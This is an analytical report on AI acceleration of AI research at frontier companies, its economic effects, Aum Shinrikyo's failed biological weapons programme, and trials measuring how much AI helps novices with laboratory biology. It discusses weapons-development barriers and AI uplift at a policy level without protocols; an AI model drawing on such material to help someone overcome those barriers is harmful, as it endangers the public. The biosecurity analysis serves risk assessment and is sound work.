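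The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, and have gained about 29 since October 2025. METR estimates that the rate is 1.9 times what it was (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

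The interval understates the uncertainty. Different assumptions about test difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may be slower. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the change, but in the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR acknowledges that its figure for AI's share of the acceleration, about 80%, is a guess.

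The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, based its new forecasts largely on this report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. They attribute 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast.

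All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, the member who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. These forecasts aren't independent evidence of a speed-up, because they would change if METR's estimate turned out to be wrong.

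The observations are easier to reconcile once we separate what each one measures.

| Observation | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as much | The amount of one kind of work |
| Workers' own estimates of their productivity | 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey; about 4 times in an Anthropic report | How much more people think they achieve |
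| METR on Anthropic | 1.9 times | How fast test scores rise, whatever the cause |
| AI Futures Project on Anthropic | 1.7 times | The part of that due to AI, using METR's guess |
| Google DeepMind in October | No significant change | How fast a different index rises at a different company |
| Google DeepMind's chief in November | "Major factor", no figure | How much AI contributes to recent gains |

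The first two figures come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The figures shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress, as one would expect if code is only one of several inputs to research. In the simple model above, an eightfold increase in one input multiplies output by only 1.8. But lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, because AI may write longer programs than people would.

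Google DeepMind's two statements don't have to conflict either. AI could contribute a great deal while progress stays on its old trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Kavukcuoglu also spoke more than a month after the report, about a period the report may not fully cover. It is harder to explain why Anthropic sped up and Google DeepMind didn't. The two companies may use AI differently, or the gap may come from their indexes.

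### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires overall progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study, thinks Anthropic already has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

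A doubling doesn't show that the process sustains itself, though. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or computing. They use past trends to estimate what this would require. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined test score, by about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to come as quickly as the last without extra staff or computing, those 4.5 points would have to make research twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

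Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity by about half, which isn't enough. In their model, the feedback has about 0.59 of the strength it needs. If staff and computing keep growing, it still eventually makes algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.59)). METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore compatible with a process that would slow down if staff and computing stopped growing.

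This offers little comfort, because the effect rises steeply near the threshold. At 12% per point the multiplier would be about 4.5, and at a little over 15% it would have no limit in the model. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, but they stress how uncertain the inputs are. Ord warns that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

They describe two ways a self-sustaining acceleration could end early. First, AI might improve only some of the algorithms a model needs. If training requires two processes and AI makes one almost instant, the other still takes as long as before, as in the example with a ceiling of 2. Second, an algorithm might be close to its best possible performance. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

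AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without getting nearly as much better at work whose results are harder to check, such as business strategy. AI research would then accelerate while the rest of the economy changed much less.

### A fast rise in ability and a slow change in the economy

The Remote Labor Index measures some of that other work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

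The measured effects on the economy are much smaller. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time and firms' use of them had no effect on employment. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

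American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month, while construction linked to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above trend. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US which found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from people whom companies never hired, so layoff figures would not include it. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause.

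Slow adoption could partly explain why the effects are small overall. Experiments have found productivity gains of 15 to 56% in particular tasks, such as writing and programming, but one report found that only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own needs. Kording and Marinescu suggest this may be a sign of saturation, though it fits at least as well with the obstacles to adoption they list elsewhere, including institutional inertia and the need for training and investment. Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because the Danish workers who used chatbots saved little time.

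Those workers used much weaker systems than today's, however, and a modest rise in success rates can make a useless tool valuable. Suppose that a client tries a free AI first, pays 10% of a professional's fee to have the result checked, and hires a professional if the AI has failed. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is 107.5% of the normal fee, so the client loses money by trying AI. At 41.3%, the average cost is 68.7%. On these assumptions, AI became worth using for such projects only when its success rate passed 10%, which happened after October 2025. Surveys that ask about the past three years mostly cover the time before that.

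These explanations are hard to separate from saturation, as the example of computers shows. At their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, computers added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth. Kording and Marinescu consider this small compared with how much computers improved, which supports saturation. But the peak came decades after companies first bought computers, which is consistent with slow adoption.

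Their model suggests a better test, which is how income is divided between intelligence and physical work. If each input earns what it adds to output, each receives half of all income in the simple case when I and P are both 1. If I then rises to 10 and the elasticity is 0.5, intelligence receives only 9%, because it is now abundant while the physical input is scarce. With an elasticity of 2, its share rises to 76%. Saturation should therefore make physical work and equipment more valuable relative to anything AI can do remotely, whereas slow adoption alone would leave the shares much as they were. In the model, wages can fall as AI takes over tasks only if workers also move out of intelligence work. The white-collar figures suggest such a move may have begun, although they don't show that AI caused it or that wages will fall.

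## Aum Shinrikyo: an attempt at mass killing with money and trained scientists

A group planning mass murder has to find the skills and equipment it lacks in secret or do without them, while a company can usually hire or buy them. The best-documented example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with money and scientists that tried to make biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. As far as anyone knows, its biological weapons never harmed anyone. Its chemical weapons killed people in two cities, though far fewer than its leader wanted.

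Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. From 2008, the team interviewed former Aum leaders in prison, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation researcher who worked on the early stages of the project, says in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical weapons because those had killed people.

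### Five years of attempts

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, who took the name Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse. He first said his followers could prevent it, and later that only they would survive it. The group had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then did doctoral research on viruses, and another senior member was a doctor.

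The group's violence escalated gradually. In 1988, a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara ordered others to secretly dispose of the body. The next year, members killed the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave the group, and then a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people close to Asahara carried out the group's crimes, including the later attacks. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for them to leave.

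In 1990, Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then decided to bring about the apocalypse. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the group set up its first biological weapons laboratories that spring. It tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and released its product near sites including the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice.

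That autumn, the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police didn't know that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land, but the leaders expected a raid and dismantled everything. Aum returned to biological weapons in 1992, this time trying to use anthrax, and carried out more attacks in 1993 that harmed nobody. Neighbours of one of its buildings complained about a foul smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

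Aum had been developing chemical weapons in parallel, and these eventually replaced the biological ones. In 1994, it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill the judges in a lawsuit involving the group. Fox News reported in 2011 that the wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight people died in a nearby apartment building. On 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour.

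The subway attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. The usual figure of 13 deaths omits a victim who died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, a death reported in iNFOnews' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). Including the eight deaths in Matsumoto, sarin killed 22 people. Aum killed 27 people in all, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

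### Why the biological programme failed

Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous form of either biological agent. He calls the failure overdetermined, because several other obstacles would probably have stopped the group even if it had obtained one.

Suppose a project has to overcome four independent obstacles, with a 10% chance of overcoming each, and good advice can raise any of those chances to 90%.

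| Obstacles that advice helps with | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One | 0.09% |
| Two | 0.8% |
| Three | 7% |
| All four | 66% |

Each improvement multiplies the chance of success by nine, so the last one adds most of the percentage points. A group with as many problems as Aum could therefore get a lot of good advice and still fail, while a group with only one serious problem left might be close to success despite having failed every time.

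Aum was also bad at learning from its failures. Its botulinum product had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no signs of poisoning. The group released it anyway. In 1993, it again went into mass production without evidence that its product could hurt anyone. It didn't take much intelligence to see what these results meant, so the problem was probably how the group dealt with bad news.

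CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, says one reason was that the leaders in charge of the projects often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Isolation made this worse. Danzig told VICE that the members had cut themselves off from the outside world and heard only from one another, so they had no independent point of reference. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

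Asahara's choices were erratic too. Bleek attributes the revival of the biological programme in 1992 to Asahara's whims, since no outside event seems to explain it. Members were also fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. Several went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for plans for an earthquake machine, and the group bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames the group's trouble with complex engineering on ideological constraints, capricious leadership and fantasies like these.

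Secrecy probably limited the skills available to Aum. Endo specialized in viruses, but both of the group's biological projects involved bacteria. An ordinary company would have hired someone with experience in bacteria, but Aum kept the work within a small circle, whose members even drove the trucks themselves. This also meant that the people reporting on the projects had their own standing tied to them.

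Fear of the police interrupted the work several times, although Danzig's team considered the police investigation "remarkably lax". The 1990 arrests were unrelated to weapons but stopped the biological programme for more than a year. Danzig regards paranoia as an important source of disruption in such groups.

Aum's chemical programme killed people despite having the same leader and the same secrecy as its biological programme. Danzig attributes this to the fact that a trained chemist can get a long way by following a recipe, while growing bacteria requires skill that comes only from practice. His team's rule of thumb is that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. But Fox News reports that Aum never found a way to spread either chemical or biological weapons precisely.

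### The same obstacles in state programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that governments had problems like Aum's, which suggests that Aum's strange leader was not the only cause. She and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that only these two countries succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even their success was limited.

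One of her examples is Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists. The virologists spent about five years learning how weapons development differed from the research they already knew, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility were training them. American veterans told her that scientists in their programme, which started from scratch, took about two decades to understand its agents well enough.

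Moving a finished design to a new site was also hard. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes how a Russian institute sent an anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, with samples and extensive written instructions. The staff there couldn't produce it until the original designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to local conditions took another three years, and the result differed from the original.

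She explains this by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. One belongs to individuals, who may not know which of their habits make an experiment work. Another belongs to a team, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A third is part of how an organisation arranges its work and passes on what people have learned. No single person can have all of these, and secret programmes like Aum's tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning because they are trying to avoid detection.

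The political scientist Michael Kenney made a related distinction in a 2010 article on Islamist militants who used the internet to learn about making weapons. He separated *techne*, the general technical knowledge that people can write down, from *mētis*, the practical know-how that comes from experience. People can learn *techne* from a website, but those who have only read instructions lack *mētis* and are likely to make mistakes.

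Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews also suggest that experts underestimate how hard it is to make a biological weapon. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

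She has strong evidence of how long the state programmes took, but a terrorist group may need less than they did. Armies wanted large stocks of weapons that worked reliably and survived storage, whereas a terrorist might be satisfied with one attack that partly worked. The early programmes also had to discover things that later scientists could read about. Neither point explains why the staff at Stepnogorsk failed even though they had the instructions.

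### A lone attacker and the case against tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, that analysts give tacit knowledge too much weight. They warn that safety assessments which rely on it may create a false sense of security. Their main example is Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work for the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011. From this case and past efforts to document laboratory work with viruses, they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put those elements into words.

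They then questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Breivik's case is good evidence that a patient person can do some difficult technical work alone, without a team or organisation to learn from. It is weaker evidence about biology, because his work was chemical and Danzig's study of Aum suggests that instructions help people more in chemistry than in biology. Breivik is also well known because he succeeded, and his case doesn't show how many people have tried something similar and failed. The bomb, which was the technically difficult part of his attack, killed eight people, while the shooting that followed killed 69.

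The two sides disagree most about how much of a skilled worker's knowledge can be put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some of it can, especially when scientists work side by side, but she thinks her opponents treat this part as the whole. She also argues that beginners can't recognise the errors in an AI system's instructions, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills. The argument about errors weakens as models improve, and the models Brent and McKelvey tested are now two years old. The argument about skills doesn't depend on the quality of the instructions. An accurate description of a task doesn't show whether a beginner could carry it out, and researchers have begun to test whether beginners can by giving them AI help with harmless laboratory work.

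### What so few cases can show

Ten years before Danzig's study, Rosenau (2001) concluded in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people claimed. He based this on the failure of Aum, which by his count was the only group that had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. A single failure makes his conclusion plausible but far from certain, because even if half of all such groups succeeded, the only one on record would have had an even chance of failing.

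Attempts may be rare because few people are interested in making them, as well as because they are difficult. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals who regard biological weapons as bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a contagious disease or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side would reveal the plan. Most people who want to cause harm find guns and bombs cheaper and more predictable. These drawbacks would matter less to someone like Asahara, who wanted the world to end.

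Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse virus genomes. One estimated 40 to 70 people in universities, while the other estimated 6,000 to 10,000, with more in industry. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice the work. If the higher estimate is right, thousands of people already have the means, and the lack of attacks is explained more by motives than by technical barriers.

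Olvera counts only one fatal biological attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at a government laboratory. He had the training and workplace that Aum lacked, so the case supports the view that skill and institutions matter. It also shows that a person who has both can act alone.

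One attack in about 40 years is too few for a reliable forecast, but the rate could rise sharply if more people became capable of an attack. If AI made the number of capable people ten times as large, and the newcomers were as likely to attack as those who are capable now, the expected rate would rise to about one attack every four years. The newcomers might be more likely to attack, because years of training and employment probably screen out some unstable people.

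The records also make it hard to tell near-successes from hopeless failures, since nobody gets hurt in either case. Even with the cooperation of senior members, Danzig's team couldn't establish whether Aum had ever produced a deadly pathogen. Investigators know about Aum's biological work largely because its sarin attacks led to arrests. If the group had given up in 1993, the samples collected after neighbours complained might never have reached a laboratory.

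Danzig drew a more worrying lesson from the case than Rosenau did. He compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. His team stressed that Aum kept trying through years of almost comical failure until something worked, and warned that "other terrorists are likely to do the same".

### What better advice could have changed

Good advice could most easily have corrected Aum's mistakes of fact and reasoning. A competent scientist could have ruled out the earthquake machine in an afternoon and told the leaders what their own test results meant. The group would then have wasted less money and time, which is a gain from intelligence in the narrow sense. Fewer failed attempts would also have given neighbours and the police fewer chances to notice something.

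Advice could have helped only partly with practical skill, because even with good feedback people need practice and a place to get it. At Stepnogorsk, on-site experts filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but the work still took three more years.

Advice probably could not have fixed the way Aum was run. Leaders who exaggerated their progress to Asahara would probably have done the same to an adviser, whose advice would then have rested on false information. A very intelligent AI system that relied on human followers to carry out its plans would have the same problem, unless it could check their work itself. Asahara also ignored evidence from his own laboratories, so he might well have ignored an adviser whose conclusions he disliked.

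However, some of these problems arose because Aum needed many skills and could trust few people. An AI system that supplied the missing expertise would let a group recruit fewer outsiders and keep its secrets more easily. In the extreme case, an attacker would work alone, as Breivik did, with no subordinates to mislead him and no accomplices to inform on him. A lone attacker with an excellent adviser would avoid much of what went wrong inside Aum, but would have to learn and do all the practical work himself.

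## A laboratory trial of AI help for beginners

Researchers can test whether an AI adviser helps a beginner with practical work, as long as the work is harmless. By 2025 they had a strong reason to do so, because AI models had begun to outscore biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But nobody knew how much such answers would help someone with little laboratory experience.

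Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment so far on this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 beginners worked on biology tasks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about half of them with AI models and the rest without. Most of the research team belongs to Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology.

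### How the trial worked

The trial had five tasks. Three of them, the core tasks, together represented building a virus from scratch, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three, since failing any one would stop a real project.

The researchers assigned 77 people at random to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, so any difference between the groups should come from either the AI or chance. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told participants what to achieve, but not how to do it or which equipment and materials to use. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but not email or chat. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind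 and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The team registered its main measure before the trial began, and its analysis plan before it learned who was in which group. It lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but still without knowing the groups. One funder, an industry body of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

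### Nine people who finished

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose that AI had no effect and the same nine people would have finished in either group. Each had about an even chance of being assigned to the AI group, so four or more of the nine would be in that group about three-quarters of the time, which is what the reported P value of 0.759 means. For a significant result at the usual 5% level, the AI group would have needed 13 completions to the internet group's five.

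The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut a beginner's chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

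Even nine completions are enough to rule out a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 40%, about 31 people in the AI group should have finished. Only four did, and a result that low would have been practically impossible at that rate. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%.

Most experts had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before anyone knew it.

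| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, but there were so few virologists that their difference from the others could be due to chance. They erred in the same direction as the weapons-programme veterans Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, who at first thought a beginner would find the work easy. People who have had a skill for years may forget how long it took to learn.

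The forecasters also estimated the chance that human action, deliberate or accidental, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. So they think laboratory skill matters, but that a fivefold increase in it would only about double the risk.

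### Signs of a smaller effect

The results for separate tasks leaned towards AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 18% | 12% |
| Core task C | 16% | 18% |
| Follow-up | 10% | 7% |

The gap in core task A was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, the success rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. But even if AI had no effect on any of the last four tasks, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

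Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a few more people getting started can put a group ahead at every step. AI did seem to help people get started, which could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

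The AI group's lead in separate tasks didn't carry over to the whole set. If success in the three core tasks were independent, the rates in the table would imply that 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group completed all three. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because people had to pass one core task before they could attempt another, and probably also because the same able people succeeded at each task. So few people completed all three that one or two more or fewer in either group would change the comparison.

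The team fitted a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in ability, to get a more precise estimate. The team chose this analysis after seeing the data, so its results are less reliable than those of a test planned in advance.

| What the ratio compares | Success with AI relative to success without it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, direct count | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
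| All three core tasks, model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical further task of this kind, model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

In the statistical model, the probability that AI helps is 78% for the core tasks and 86% for a typical further task. AI most likely gives a modest benefit, though it may give none. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial of a different task at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of five beginners with AI completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time, and experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial adds little evidence.

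### Answering questions instead of doing the work

Beginners gained much more from AI on problems they could solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) with eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The study came from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI.

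Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, about three and a half times as high. The confidence interval corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold improvement. This range barely overlaps with the range of 0.24 to 2.62 for finishing the core laboratory tasks.

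On a test of practical virology questions, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models usually scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while beginners who could consult several models scored 25%. Beginners therefore failed to use some of the models' knowledge even on tests that involved no laboratory work.

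One reason may be that beginners find it hard to judge whether an answer is right. When participants said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake can do more harm in a laboratory than in a written test, because it can waste days of work and the person may not know which decision caused the failure.

Besides the kind of work, the two studies also differed in their participants and problems. Some people in the computer study had experience testing language models, and its problems were not written versions of the laboratory tasks. The difference between gains of about 3.5 times and about 1.4 times is therefore only a rough measure of how AI's help with answering questions compares with its help with laboratory work. AI also made no clear difference to one of the longer computer tasks, perhaps because every participant received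 the most important research paper at the start.

### How much of the gap was bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from November 2026, found that poor advice from the models also contributed to the laboratory result, which many people had taken as proof that beginners lacked practical skill. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and focused on one core task that began with decisions people could make at a computer, before any hands-on work.

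Sixty people in the AI group got as far as making these decisions, and 12 completed the task. According to the notebooks, 31 of the 60 relied on at least one wrong decision in their final attempt and could not have succeeded, however skilful they were. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as deciding correctly, which made it seem that most of them failed at the hands-on work.

| AI group, one core task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
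|---|---|---|
| Made the decisions | 60 | 60 |
| Decided correctly | 56 (93%) | 29 (48%) |
| Of those, completed the hands-on work | 12 (21%) | 12 (41%) |

On these figures, the decisions were nearly as large an obstacle as the hands-on work. Fewer than half the participants got past each one. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. That part of the gap came from missing knowledge, which better models can supply.

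More than half of those who decided correctly still failed, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the practical barrier was small. Those who decided correctly may also have been more capable than the others, so their 41% success rate is probably too high an estimate for everyone else. If all 60 had decided correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. A third of the 12 went on to complete all the core tasks. At the same rate, perfect advice on those decisions would have raised the number who finished everything from four to about eight, still well short of the 13 needed for a significant result.

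Better models would probably help with the other tasks too, but current models are still unreliable at some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. Answers from the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Adding a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Some low-scoring choices may have been reasonable, since a laboratory's own decision isn't always the only good one.

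Only a new trial could show how much the improved advice helps beginners in the lab. Active Site plans to repeat its experiment, but no results with 2026 models seem to have appeared by early December. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the METR article that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He would like to see such trials every six months.

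A repeat of the same size would detect a large effect but not a small one. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the group using AI to finish in a 2026 repeat. Reliably distinguishing 7% from 5% would take more than 2,000 people in each group, while distinguishing 25% from 5% would take about 50.

### How much laboratory skill is tacit

A week before the reanalysis, SecureBio published a broader argument against relying on beginners' lack of tacit knowledge for protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak say the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

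| Skill | Time a beginner needs, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the expert judgment at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. About 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter an international competition in engineering biological systems each year. Written and filmed instructions are easy to find, and many procedures still work despite small mistakes.

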